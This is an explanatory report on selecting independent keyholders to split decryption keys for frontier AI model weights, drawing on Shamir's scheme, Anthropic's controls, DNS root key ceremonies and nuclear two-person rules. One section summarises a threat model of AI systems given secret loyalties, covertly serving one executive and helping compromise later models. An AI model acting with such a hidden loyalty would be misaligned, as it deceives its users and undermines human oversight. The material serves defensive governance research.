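# Choosing independent keyholders for shared custody of frontier AI model weights

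## Key shares, quorums and the people they are meant to restrain

Under shared custody of AI model weights, a company encrypts its strongest models and divides the decryption key among several people, so that nobody, including the chief executive, can use or copy a model until enough of those people agree. The mathematics dates from the 1970s, and choosing the keyholders is harder. The company's chief executive, founders and senior managers would normally choose them, but the arrangement also has to limit these leaders' own access.

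### Model weights and the key that locks them

A trained AI model consists largely of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a usable copy and enough chips can run the model or alter it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave the main reason for guarding weights in a May 2025 report on its security measures: a thief who runs stolen weights on other machines escapes the company's monitoring and safeguards. The thief can also train the model further until it stops refusing harmful requests. Copying the weights costs almost nothing compared with training the model. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar from the research organisation Forethought, cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027.

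The size of the weights file gives some protection against theft. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic describes its weights as "multi-terabyte" and says it limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold them, which makes a large theft slower and easier to notice. If the file is encrypted with a standard modern cipher, it is useless without a 256-bit key, which is only 32 bytes and fits on a slip of paper. People inside the company already have access to the encrypted file, so whoever among them controls the key controls the model.

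### Splitting the key

In *How to Share a Secret* (1979), the cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard way of dividing a key. It uses the fact that two points determine a straight line but one point does not. Suppose the key is the number 17, and a company wants three people to hold pieces of it, any two of which are enough to recover it. A computer picks a random slope, say 5, and takes the line y = 17 + 5x. It gives the first person the point (1, 22), the second (2, 27) and the third (3, 32), and then erases the line. If the first and third people combine their points, they see that y rises by 10 while x rises by 2, so the slope is 5. The key is the value of y at x = 0, which is 22 − 5 = 17. The second person alone cannot work out the key, because a line through (2, 27) can cross the vertical axis at any height, so any key is possible.

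This toy version does leak a little. If slopes are always whole numbers, the second person can work out that the key is odd. Real systems do the arithmetic modulo a large prime number p, which removes the leak and leaves every candidate key equally likely. To require k people out of n, the computer replaces the line with a random polynomial of degree k − 1,

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹ (mod p),

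where s is the key and the other coefficients are random. It hands out the values of f at x = 1, 2, …, n. Any k of these values determine the polynomial and so give back s, which is f(0), while k − 1 of them rule out no value of s at all.

Each of these values is a key share. A keyholder is a person or body that holds a share and can give or refuse it when somebody requests access. The quorum is the number of keyholders who must agree, so a 4-of-7 quorum requires any four of the seven.

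Shamir's method protects the key only until it is used. The shares must then be combined, and anyone who saw the assembled key could write it down and never need the keyholders again. So the shares should be combined inside hardware that releases the key only to an approved program. Part of this already exists. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes a specification from the company OPAQUE that keeps weights encrypted until the receiving machine supplies cryptographic evidence that it meets agreed conditions. A key broker then seals the key to that one running program. OPAQUE designed this to protect a developer from its customers, and the developer sets the conditions, so it doesn't limit the developer's own leadership unless someone else must also sign. The check also cannot distinguish a legitimate hardware key from one that an attacker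 has already extracted from the chip. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, who ranked hardware protection of running models fourth among security priorities and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth.

A keyholder's refusal matters only while no usable copy of the weights exists outside the scheme. That condition is hard to meet for a commercial model. Anthropic lists Claude Opus 4.6 as available directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, and some machine has to decrypt the weights before the model can answer anyone. No company could convene a quorum for every query. A more plausible scheme would let approved servers run an approved version continuously and ask the keyholders to approve rarer requests, such as exporting a copy, retraining the model, or running it with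 its safeguards and logging switched off.

An alternative is to split the model itself. *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (2018), by Miljan Martic, Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind, proposes that each party hold some of the network's weights, so that using the model requires everyone's cooperation. Security then depends on how much training a party would need to rebuild the missing part. In experiments on image recognition and on agents that play video games, the kind and position of the missing weights mattered more than their number. Splitting the model looks like weaker protection against leadership than splitting a key. One of Shamir's shares gives its holder no information about the key, whereas part of a network reduces the training needed to rebuild the rest, and leadership has the data and chips to do that training. Leadership's ability to train models also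 limits key-splitting. Keyholders can lock a finished model, but leadership can order the training of another, so new models would have to enter the scheme as soon as they exist.

### Theft, and misuse from the top

Shared custody can guard against two very different dangers. One is that a criminal group, a rival or a junior employee steals the weights. The other is that the company's leaders, who don't need to steal anything because they already control its systems, use their access to gain power over others.

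Davidson and colleagues make the fullest case for taking the second danger seriously. They consider who would be able to use future AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as cyber offence, weapons development and political strategy. When they wrote, in April 2025, many employees of AI companies could use the strongest models, and the public got restricted versions some months later. They expect fewer people to have access in future. Companies will limit access to dangerous models for safety reasons, but a chief executive could demand an exemption without monitoring, perhaps arguing that it raises productivity or reduces legal liability, and employees would find this hard to prevent. Meanwhile, AI systems would take over the research that human staff do, which removes the staff's reason for having access. Davidson and colleagues call the result exclusive access, and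 a few people who had it might direct an enormous AI workforce while hiding how capable it is.

Their other route uses what they call secret loyalties. An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its users while working for the interests of one person. Davidson and colleagues concede that, when they wrote, it would have been very difficult to build a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed, because the work is extensive and technical. But an executive with sole use of strong research models could have those models do the work. Each compromised generation could then help compromise the next, until such systems reach governments and armies.

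These arguments concern systems more advanced than those of 2025, and the report makes no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power. It suggests that many would-be offenders are opportunists, who would act only if they had an easy chance. If that is right, even a fairly modest lock helps a lot, but against someone determined and patient, the lock has to survive a long effort to remove it.

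Davidson and colleagues base their recommendations on the premise that security must hold against the most senior insiders. They suggest allowing access to models without the usual safeguards only through interfaces that log and monitor use, or with permission from several parties. They propose dividing model development among separate teams and having several people review the code to guard against secret loyalties. They also want companies to compute a digital fingerprint of the weights straight after training and store it in several safe places, so that later tampering can be detected. Outside the security system, they want strong independent boards, outside audits of the models, and wider sharing of the strongest capabilities with employees, auditors and public bodies.

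Key shares protect against exclusive access better than against secret loyalties. A quorum that must approve any unmonitored use of a model blocks exclusive access directly. A secret loyalty enters during training, before the model is a finished file that can be locked, so keyholders could prevent it only if training runs and later adjustments also needed their consent. Researchers adjust models constantly, and requiring a quorum for each adjustment would slow them enough to give leadership a respectable reason to abolish the requirement.

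### What developers do now

Two-party approval is the nearest existing practice. Anthropic described a plan for it in October 2024 while preparing for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its name for the stronger protections it gives to its more dangerous models. The system was working by May 2025. According to Anthropic, an employee who needs access to weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification and have a second party authorise the request when it is made. The permission expires after a limited period. Anthropic counted this among more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers.

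The later descriptions are shorter. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that "a second employee" must approve a request, and withheld some further detail for public safety reasons. According to a security blog's commentary on the company's next report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), two-party approval is still one of ten listed controls. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which.

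The logic is sound against theft, because an attacker who has taken over one account must still deceive or corrupt a second person. But the check may weaken as it becomes routine. Anthropic reports a related weakness in how its employees review the commands its coding assistant proposes. Their review appears weak against even simple disguises, probably because they almost never see anything malicious and stop being careful. Someone who approves weight access for colleagues every week could well become careless in the same way.

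A second signature restrains leadership much less. The approver reports directly or indirectly to the person asking, and leadership decides the approver's pay, promotion and continued employment. A chief executive who is refused can look for a more willing subordinate, or tell the team that runs the approval software to change it. The request still creates a witness and probably a record, which may make an executive who fears exposure hesitate, but the witness is also an employee and subject to the same pressure.

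Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes "sophisticated insiders", defined as those who have persistent access to the systems that process weights or can request temporary access. This definition covers the employees who use the approval procedure. Until May 2025, Anthropic's policy explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic widened the exclusion that month, shortly before the protections came into force. According to the blog, Anthropic still excluded sophisticated insiders in August 2026, along with the most capable state attackers, and said that no frontier developer then met the higher bar.

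Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) does, however, describe a stronger rule for a future stage at which AI can replace the company's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. It recommends that developers at that stage use compartmentalisation, controls and monitoring to restrict the ability of every insider, "up to and including the company's CEO", to get round the rules on internal use. This is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to such recommendations unilaterally. Its own plan for the same stage includes logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for, among other things, concerning behaviour by insiders. Such logging helps people detect misuse but does not give anyone the power to refuse.

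Outside the companies, the research institute RAND has done much of the work on protecting weights. In 2024, Sella Nevo and colleagues there proposed a scale of five security levels. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, sets out 262 controls for the third level, adapted from an American government catalogue. The controls cover 31 attack vectors, and RAND expects a developer could introduce them within six to twelve months. RAND names organised cybercrime and insider threats as the dangers. The report's summary treats insiders as one category, but a chief executive, unlike other insiders, can order a change to the controls.

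No frontier developer is publicly known to give a key share, or any equivalent veto over access to weights, to someone outside its management and staff. The closest case on record is Anthropic's second approver, who is an employee.

### Whether boards and the law are enough

A company's board can already dismiss its chief executive, shareholders can sue, and courts can punish much of what a power-hungry executive would have to do, including fraud and sabotage. One could therefore argue that keyholders add expense and delay to solve a problem that corporate governance and criminal law already cover. Requiring them could also do harm in an emergency, if the company needed to retrain a faulty model quickly and could not reach enough keyholders.

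The objection has some force when a company depends on human staff, because serious misuse would need many participants and any of them might talk. It weakens as AI systems replace those participants. Boards and courts mostly act after somebody has discovered and proved wrongdoing, whereas a keyholder acts before anyone gets access to the weights. In the cases that worry Davidson and colleagues, a company's leaders conceal what its models can do, and they may control the police by the time a court hears evidence against them. The disagreement is therefore about how much warning there would be. Someone who expects misuse to be slow and visible enough for dismissal or prosecution to stop it has little reason to want key shares, but those remedies would come too late if misuse were quick and hidden.

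Keyholders need boards and law in any case. A chief executive who can order engineers to rebuild the system without its locks can get round any quorum, and only another authority can forbid that order. Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader might remove many of their safeguards, but they argue that a leader cannot remove some of them alone, such as government oversight, and that a coalition of other powerful people may defend the rest. They add that leaders will find it harder to justify removing measures that are cheap and efficient.

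### Four questions about a keyholder

Keyholders can restrain leadership only if they are independent, meaning they can refuse without losing their position, their income or the information they need to judge. Four questions test their independence: who appoints them, who can remove them, who pays them, and who controls what they know.

Appointment matters even when nobody gives improper instructions, because a chief executive can choose like-minded keyholders, who will approve in good conscience what a stranger would have questioned. If leaders can replace a keyholder at will, a refusal lasts only until they find a successor. A keyholder who owns stock in the company, or belongs to a firm that hopes to sell it other services, may also stand to lose far more than the fee for holding a key share.

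Information is the easiest of the four to overlook. The person who wants access usually writes the explanation that comes with the request. A keyholder who cannot check whether a "routine security test" is really one has to approve it on trust or refuse it blindly, and a keyholder who refuses blindly too often will soon look like an obstacle.

Anthropic's second approver depends on the company in all four respects. The company hires, pays and can dismiss the approver, and a colleague supplies the stated reason for the request. The approver may still refuse. Officials and soldiers have refused orders when they had more to lose, and Davidson and colleagues count that reluctance among the oldest checks on power. But an arrangement that relies on it depends on the courage of whichever employee receives the request. Fixing three of the four dependencies is not enough either, because a keyholder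 with a secure post and an independent income still depends on leadership if leadership supplies the only account of what the access is for.

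## The volunteers who hold keys for the internet's root zone

Since 2010, volunteers from outside the organisations that run the internet's naming system have helped guard its most important cryptographic key. No other public scheme with outside keyholders has run as long. The scheme's operator publishes the rules, the keyholders' names and recordings of the sessions they take part in, so anyone can see how it recruits keyholders and what it does when they cannot attend.

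### What the root key signs

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Its top level, the root zone, lists the servers responsible for .org, .com and every other ending. The original design gave computers no way to tell a genuine answer from a forged one, so engineers later added digital signatures. IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) divides the signing between two organisations. Verisign, an American company, signs the root zone with a zone signing key. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an affiliate of the non-profit ICANN, holds the key signing key, which it uses to sign Verisign's keys. Computers that check signatures store the public half of PTI's key and accept any records they can trace back to it. Someone who obtained the private half could sign false zone keys and, if they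 also controlled a victim's network traffic, pass off forged addresses as genuine.

### A key ceremony from start to finish

PTI does this work under the name IANA, the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority. According to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, it usually uses the private key four times a year, at events called key ceremonies. These take place at two sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) lists the attendees as staff from ICANN and Verisign, external auditors, occasional guests, and the volunteers, whose official title is Trusted Community Representatives. A month or two before each ceremony, Verisign sends IANA a file of the public keys that need signatures for the next calendar quarter.

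The private key is kept in a hardware security module, a machine that can destroy the key if tampered with. The machine never connects to a network, as a serving volunteer explains in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025). To reach it, a ceremony administrator and an internal witness must open the safe room together. Two safe security controllers then open the two safes, which contain the machine and a set of deposit boxes.

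Each site has seven volunteers called crypto officers, and three of them must be present with their metal keys. Every deposit box takes two keys, one from an officer and one from the administrator, according to Stackscale's *Root DNSSEC KSK ceremony*. Each box holds a smart card, and the machine will work only after three officers' cards have been inserted one at a time. The cards' PIN gives no protection, because IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets it to 11223344 for all of them and publishes it. Counting the administrator, the witness and the two controllers, at least seven people in four roles must take part.

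The participants check that the file's digital fingerprint matches the one Verisign sent. The machine then signs the keys, and staff send the signatures back to Verisign. Three officers must stay while the machine is active. Each signature can be valid for at most 21 days and must normally expire within 180 days of signing, which limits how far into the future signatures from a misused session could be used.

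A ceremony usually takes three to four hours. Cameras and logs record every entry to the secure areas, and IANA's *DNSSEC Information* publishes the scripts, audit logs, photographs and outside auditors' reports. At *Root KSK Ceremony 62*, held in El Segundo on 12 August 2026, the participants signed the keys for the last quarter of the year and destroyed two signing machines. Anyone can still watch the broadcast.

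Seven other volunteers, the recovery key share holders, do not normally attend. Each holds a card containing one share of the recovery key, which decrypts a backup of the root key. Any five of the seven shares can rebuild the recovery key, but the encrypted backup stays in the operator's safes, so restoring it requires both the holders and staff. IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives* suggests keeping the card in a bank deposit box. Once a year each holder proves possession, typically by sending a photograph of the share with a secret phrase that IANA supplies. If more than one share goes missing, IANA starts planning to split the recovery key again.

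IANA calculates that if 5% of the people in trusted roles were dishonest, the chance of finding a group able to collude to obtain the key would be below one in a million. The volunteers account for only part of that protection, since on the same assumption the chance that three or more of a site's seven crypto officers are dishonest is about 0.4%, or one in 266. The rest comes from people in other roles, who work for PTI or ICANN but whom the calculation treats as independent of one another. If the leaders of those organisations told all of them to cooperate, the chance of collusion would rise to one in 266.

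### Recruiting and replacing the volunteers

IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* asks for integrity, sound judgment, some understanding of the DNS and willingness to serve without pay. It puts less weight on technical expertise, and aims for a group diverse in geography and experience. Anyone can apply by sending a statement of interest, except people from organisations affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign. The original rules, which ICANN (2010) published before the first ceremony, also excluded people affiliated with the United States Department of Commerce. The American government gave up its stewardship of IANA's functions in 2016.

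IANA's staff choose among the applicants when a place opens, and they keep their discussions of candidates confidential. They check each candidate's employment history, references, education and, where local law allows, credit record. IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* requires a new check with fresh documents every five years. IANA publishes the name and country of each person chosen. Its *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 14 crypto officers and seven recovery holders from 17 countries, with 12 vetted backups.

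Crypto officers have no fixed term, but IANA may retire them after five years. It may also dismiss an officer who cannot attend at least one ceremony a year. IANA retires at most one long-serving officer at each scheduled ceremony, starting with whoever has served longest. Departing volunteers hand over their keys or cards in person. For years IANA rarely retired officers. Of the 14 crypto officers appointed in 2010, ten served for at least 12 years, and one of them is still serving. Turnover has since increased, and 11 of the present 14 started in 2022 or later. Recovery holders have no term limit, and three have served since 2010.

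The first volunteers paid their own way to ceremonies. ICANN began reimbursing them in 2014, the year it held a public review of the scheme. Under IANA's *Travel Support for Trusted Community Representatives*, ICANN now pays for an economy air ticket and a hotel, plus $300 per ceremony for meals, taxis and similar expenses. Volunteers may decline the support. Nobody earns a living from the role, so an officer who falls out with IANA loses a title and one or two trips a year, a much smaller penalty than an employee faces for refusing a chief executive.

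### A stuck safe, a pandemic and a new key

IANA's *News* reported that a ceremony was postponed in February 2020 because a mechanical failure kept a safe at the facility from opening. The timetable left room for the delay, since the keys signed at a February ceremony are normally for the quarter beginning in April.

The pandemic was harder to handle because the volunteers could no longer travel. IANA announced contingency plans on 26 March 2020 and revised its key policy on 7 April so that it could produce signatures further in advance than usual. Crypto officers sent their deposit-box keys to the operator's staff and followed the ceremonies remotely. Face-to-face ceremonies returned in 2022, according to NOG.fi, a Finnish network operators' forum.

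The emergency arrangement kept the root zone signed, but it gave one organisation every metal key needed for a signing, which outside keyholders exist to prevent. The volunteers could still watch, and auditors could still examine the logs. Those auditors have now completed 16 consecutive yearly reports on the root key without noting an exception, including those for the pandemic years. A clean audit shows that staff followed the written procedure, but in this case the operator had rewritten the procedure shortly beforehand.

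The policy still lets the operator make signatures early, and store them until they are due, if it has reason to fear that later ceremonies cannot take place. Verisign must consent and executives on both sides must approve, but the clause does not require separate consent from the volunteers. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) covers cases where officers cannot attend. Staff should postpone the ceremony if the existing signatures will last long enough. Otherwise, they may ask the officers to send their keys. If staff cannot get the keys, they drill open the boxes, film the event and sign statements about it.

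Replacing the root key itself has been slow. IANA planned the first change for October 2017 but delayed it a year because more of the computers that check signatures than expected did not yet recognise the new key. The pandemic prevented the next change, planned for 2021. Staff generated another key in 2023 but abandoned it because the maker of the signing machines was ending production. They generated the present key on new hardware in 2024 and published it in January 2025. By July 2026, ICANN was reporting that over 95% of the computers sending it data had adopted the key.

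The change took place on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, relays ICANN's statement of 15 October that the change had finished as planned. ICANN had received reports of effects on some systems and was still assessing whether the change had caused them. The operator intends to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

All of these problems involved equipment, travel or outdated software, so they are weak evidence about what would happen if ICANN's leaders wanted a signature that the crypto officers thought improper.

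### How far the comparison holds

The permission to drill shows the scheme's main weakness as a model for restraining leadership. The signing machine and the smart cards stay in the operator's buildings, and an officer's metal key opens only a box in one of them. An operator willing to break its own rules could drill three boxes and use the published PIN. It would struggle to hide this from the cameras, the auditors and the officers who next opened their boxes, but they could do little to stop it. The recovery holders keep their shares off site, but the operator needs those shares only after losing its working machines, so at other times the holders could not block anything by refusing. For keyholders to have a veto over model weights, their shares would have to be kept outside the company's premises and be necessary for every unlocking.

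The operator also controls the rules and the membership. A committee of PTI and ICANN representatives can amend the practice statement, decides for itself which amendments count as material, and can bring urgent ones into force on publication. IANA selects the volunteers and can retire most of the crypto officers within a few years. This control over appointment and removal leaves them hardly more secure than Anthropic's second approver. But they have careers elsewhere and a technical community that expects to hear from them. IANA's *Call for volunteers as Trusted Community Representatives* describes them as ambassadors who report back on whether IANA is managing the key properly. A public complaint from several of them would probably harm an organisation that depends on that community's confidence.

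The volunteers are well informed, largely because their task is narrow. They confirm that the operator followed a procedure and have no say over what the root zone contains. In LACNIC's *15 Years Safeguarding the Internet Root*, a retiring crypto officer describes the role as witnessing that the key is used securely and according to established protocols. The correct result is fixed in advance, so an officer can compare what happens in the room with the script and the fingerprint. Because a request to retrain a model or export a copy has no correct result set beforehand, keyholders for weights would need either detailed rules to check against or the authority to judge requests themselves.

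The timetable also suits unpaid volunteers with other jobs, who can manage one or two planned trips a year. The operator must be able to arrange a ceremony at 30 days' notice, and it expects to hold an emergency one about 48 to 72 hours after announcing it. But an AI company might need approvals every week, and in an emergency it might need them in much less than three days.

A company also cannot recall a stolen copy of its weights, whereas the root zone's operator can replace a leaked key, and the stolen one eventually becomes useless. The root scheme relies heavily on making misuse visible afterwards, which helps much less when the theft cannot be undone.

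## Nuclear two-person control and personnel screening

Neither the misuse of a nuclear weapon nor the theft of model weights can be undone. The American military guards against misuse by its own people by requiring them to work in pairs around nuclear weapons and by screening them far more intrusively than IANA screens its volunteers.

### The two-person rule

The Department of the Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020, amended 2022) normally prohibits anyone from being alone in a "no-lone zone", a place where one person could tamper with a nuclear weapon or a critical component. A team needs at least two members who have passed reliability screening, finished their safety training and been assigned to the task. Each must also be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure", so a guard who doesn't understand a technician's work cannot serve as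 the technician's second person.

Team members must step in at once to stop a wrong act. They must also report any time a lone person could have tampered with a weapon, even if nothing happened. During some missile maintenance, the Air Force also secures a door with two combination locks, and no individual may know both combinations.

The Department of the Air Force's 2013 version of the two-person rule aimed to "make sure" that a lone individual could not perform a wrong act, while the present version aims only to minimise and detect opportunities for one.

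Department of the Air Force safety rules for land-based missiles require two authorised people at any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific rule makes an exception. The launch equipment also requires two people. *Two-man rule*, a reference article on nuclear command, describes two keys placed too far apart for one person to turn both in the short time allowed.

Two-person control depends on the second person knowing beforehand what a correct action looks like. Nuclear crews must follow safety procedures exactly as written, so the second person can compare a colleague's actions with a checklist, much as the root key's crypto officers follow a script.

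### Screening, observation and removal

Commanders use the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) to decide who may work with nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, last amended May 2022) contains the current rules. A certifying official judges each candidate, and a reviewing official manages the programme and examines proposed removals. Positions are "critical" if they combine access with technical knowledge, as with launch crews and weapons technicians, and "controlled" if they involve access alone, as with crane operators and many guards.

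Before certifying a candidate, the official reviews their background investigation and personnel file and interviews them in person. Medical staff review the candidate's health records and report anything that might affect reliability. Drug testing is mandatory. The official also considers the candidate's finances, because heavy debt may tempt someone into crime and unexplained wealth may come from crime. Investigators repeat the background check every five years, the same interval IANA uses. Someone whose investigation is unfinished can receive interim certification, but two people with interim certification may not form a team.

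Certification then depends on continued observation. The certifying official must often observe people's behaviour, and everyone in the programme must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that could affect reliability. For staff the official doesn't routinely see, the manual lists substitutes such as extra interviews, drug tests, and checks of medical, criminal and credit records.

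The certifying official can suspend someone from nuclear duties without starting a permanent removal. A suspension lasts up to three months at first, and the official can extend it to a year. Suspension suits an illness, a course of medication or a period of stress, when the person may have done nothing wrong.

Permanent removal is called decertification. The official must give written reasons within 15 working days, and the reviewing official then has another 15 to announce a finding. If the reviewing official approves, the removal goes on the person's permanent record, and only the head of the military service or defence agency concerned can reinstate them.

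### How many people lose their certification

The physician Herbert Abrams collected the Defense Department's yearly totals. Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, gives figures for 1975 to 1990, including these:

| Year | People in the PRP | Decertified | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1983 | 104,772 | 5,085 | 4.9% |
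| 1986 | 97,693 | 2,531 | 2.6% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

Drug abuse accounted for 30% of removals over the whole period, and alcohol for 11%. Another 20% were for mental, physical or character traits, and most of the rest followed court-martial or criminal convictions, poor attitude or negligence. Abrams attributes the fall in the 1980s mainly to the drug testing and "zero tolerance" policy that the military introduced in 1981.

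The programme has since become much smaller. It covered 10,603 people at the end of 2016, according to *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. By then the Air Force had moved its security forces, another 36,464 people, into a separate reliability programme, so the total is not directly comparable with Abrams's.

A removal rate of 3 to 5% a year shows that initial screening is not enough, since everyone removed had already passed it. It is harder to infer from the rate how many unstable people remain. Abrams concluded from the 1990 figure that at least 1,900 were in the nuclear forces at any one time. That doesn't follow, because those 1,900 had been caught, and the number still undetected could be larger or smaller. When the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1985) reported his earlier figures of about 5,000 removals a year, a Defense Department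 spokesman replied that the military was satisfied with the programme. Removal figures alone can't show whether Abrams's concern or the military's satisfaction was justified.

Individual cases are better evidence of what the programme misses. Abrams describes several at the Bangor submarine base in Washington State. In January 1989 an 18-year-old Marine with PRP certification shot himself in a guard tower after weeks of talking about suicide and claiming to be the reincarnation of a dead soldier. A year later a submarine technician killed two crew members, a shop assistant and then himself. Navy investigators found that he was known to drink heavily, carry an unregistered gun and call himself a trained assassin. In both cases the warning signs had not reached the people who could have suspended the men.

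### Minot and Malmstrom

Two later failures involved whole units. On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded twelve cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber bound for Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, where the missiles were to be retired. Six of them mistakenly carried nuclear warheads. The crews who took the missiles out of storage and moved them to the aircraft skipped required checks, and a member of the flight crew inspected only the missiles on one side, none of which had nuclear warheads. The bomber stood overnight without the guard that nuclear weapons require and flew to Louisiana the next day. Airmen at Barksdale noticed the warheads hours after it landed, about 36 hours after they left storage.

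Air Force investigators found that staff had replaced the official scheduling process with an informal one and had come to follow handling standards less strictly. Several teams of screened and trained people had each relied on someone else's check, without any conspiracy among them. A second person adds little protection if they share the first person's habits.

In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been cheating on their monthly proficiency tests by sharing answers, partly by text message. Investigators had discovered the cheating during a drugs inquiry. By the end of the month they had implicated 92 officers, nearly half of the base's launch crews, including some who had known about the cheating and kept silent. The pass mark was 90%, but Deborah Lee James, then Secretary of the Air Force, said commanders were using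 perfect scores to decide promotions.

These officers also sat in pairs at the launch controls, each responsible for catching the other's errors. Officers who tolerated the sharing of test answers might well have reported a colleague who helped with an unauthorised launch, which is far more serious. Still, the case shows that a duty to report can fail across a large group when reporting would hurt friends and careers. Experiments on dishonesty in pairs suggest something similar.

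In 2014, the Secretary of Defense ordered two reviews of the nuclear forces in response to incidents involving them and their senior leaders. According to GAO, the reviews found that the reliability programmes had become too complex and that frequent, intrusive inspections led units to focus more on preparing for inspectors than on making sure their people were reliable. Inspectors now rely less on auditing records and more on asking questions and discussing scenarios. Keyholders for model weights could also put passing audits ahead of reliability if an auditor only counted completed approval forms.

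### Whether extra guards make a site safer

After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the facilities less secure, for three reasons. First, extra safeguards help only if they fail independently, and an added guard may be an insider who lets the attackers in. Second, guards may shirk because they expect others to do the work. Third, managers who feel better protected may take greater risks.

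To illustrate the first reason, suppose one guard in a hundred were corrupt and any corrupt guard could betray the site alone. A force of ten would then have a 9.6% chance of containing at least one traitor, and a force of twenty would have an 18.2% chance. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that the mechanisms are coherent, but not how strong they are at real sites.

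*Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Matthew Bunn, 2004), a reply to Sagan, argues that the case for larger guard forces rests on the threat of outside attack, since a few loyal guards cannot stop a large armed group. Adding guards is worthwhile until the added risk of betrayal outweighs the added strength. A site can reduce that risk by screening its guards and limiting what any of them can do alone.

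Sagan's first reason applies to keyholders only under some approval rules. If a company adds a keyholder who must approve every request, a traitor in that role cannot open anything alone. But if it adds keyholders without raising the quorum, an intruder has more people to corrupt. His second reason applies under either rule, because a keyholder who sees six other names on a request may assume that someone else has read it.

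### Orders from the president

The two-person rule restrains subordinates. The Department of the Air Force's safety standards call for measures against deliberate launch, but exempt launches under emergency war orders or directed by "competent authority". Under the department's instruction, designers are also to treat targeting data from national command channels as valid on receipt.

A US president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement. Advisers can object, and officers check that the order is authentic, but none of them has a formal veto. The two people at the launch controls also confirm that the order is authentic, then carry it out.

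In 1973 Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. He had not refused an order, but the Air Force took him off the course and eventually discharged him. It held that a launch officer did not need to know the answer, while Hering maintained that his conscience required one.

The usual defence of sole authority is speed. A president who learns of incoming missiles may have only minutes to respond, and a deterrent that needed a committee's consent might not work. Officers also have a duty to disobey unlawful orders. General John Hyten, then commander of American nuclear forces, said in 2017 that he would tell a president if an order was illegal. This duty does restrain a president, but it depends on the officer who receives the order and on how clear the law is at that moment.

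Speed matters much less for model weights than for nuclear weapons, because few requests to export or retrain a model need an answer within minutes. A company that copied the nuclear arrangement exactly would have two reliable engineers present at every transfer, both obeying the chief executive. Two-party authorization at AI developers already provides something close to this.

### Screening weight keyholders

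The personnel rules are more useful to a company than the chain of command. Background and financial checks would help identify keyholders whom an outsider could bribe or blackmail. The substitutes for daily observation suit outside keyholders, whom nobody in the company sees at work. The full medical review, however, would probably deter many good candidates and may be unlawful in some countries. Temporary suspension is also worth copying because it allows action on an early warning, such as a sudden debt, without proof of misconduct.

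Deciding who should run the checks is harder. The Department of Defense's manual calls the Personnel Reliability Program "the commander's program" and requires decertification whenever a certifying official loses confidence in someone, even if there are no other grounds. That makes sense when the commander answers for the weapons and the danger is a disturbed or disloyal subordinate. But if the chief executive's staff held the same power over keyholders, they could treat a refusal to approve a request as a sign of unreliability. Without dismissing anyone, they might get their way by suspending a keyholder for three months shortly before a disputed request. They could also use keyholders' medical and financial files to pressure them privately.

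A company's leaders could also use screening to shape the group of keyholders before any dispute arose. The PRP requires "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty", which is reasonable for people who must carry out orders. A company that asked keyholders for a positive attitude towards its plans would screen out the sceptics it most needs. The PRP also doesn't require its reviewing officials to hold certified positions, so a company that copied its structure could leave its most senior people unscreened.

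An outside body could do the vetting and tell the company only whether a person had passed. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), lists wider access to government personnel vetting among the ways officials could help AI developers. Government vetting would keep vetting files away from the company's leadership, but it would also give officials some say over who can serve, which matters if a government might want the weights. Whoever does the vetting, suspending a keyholder should not lower the number of approvals required. Otherwise, anyone able to suspend keyholders could reduce that number one person at a time.

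## Company directors as keyholders

A company that wants keyholders who can refuse its chief executive could give key shares to its directors, without creating a new institution. Directors already have the authority to dismiss the chief executive, and on most large boards the majority are outside directors, who have no job at the company to lose.

### Authority, duties and information

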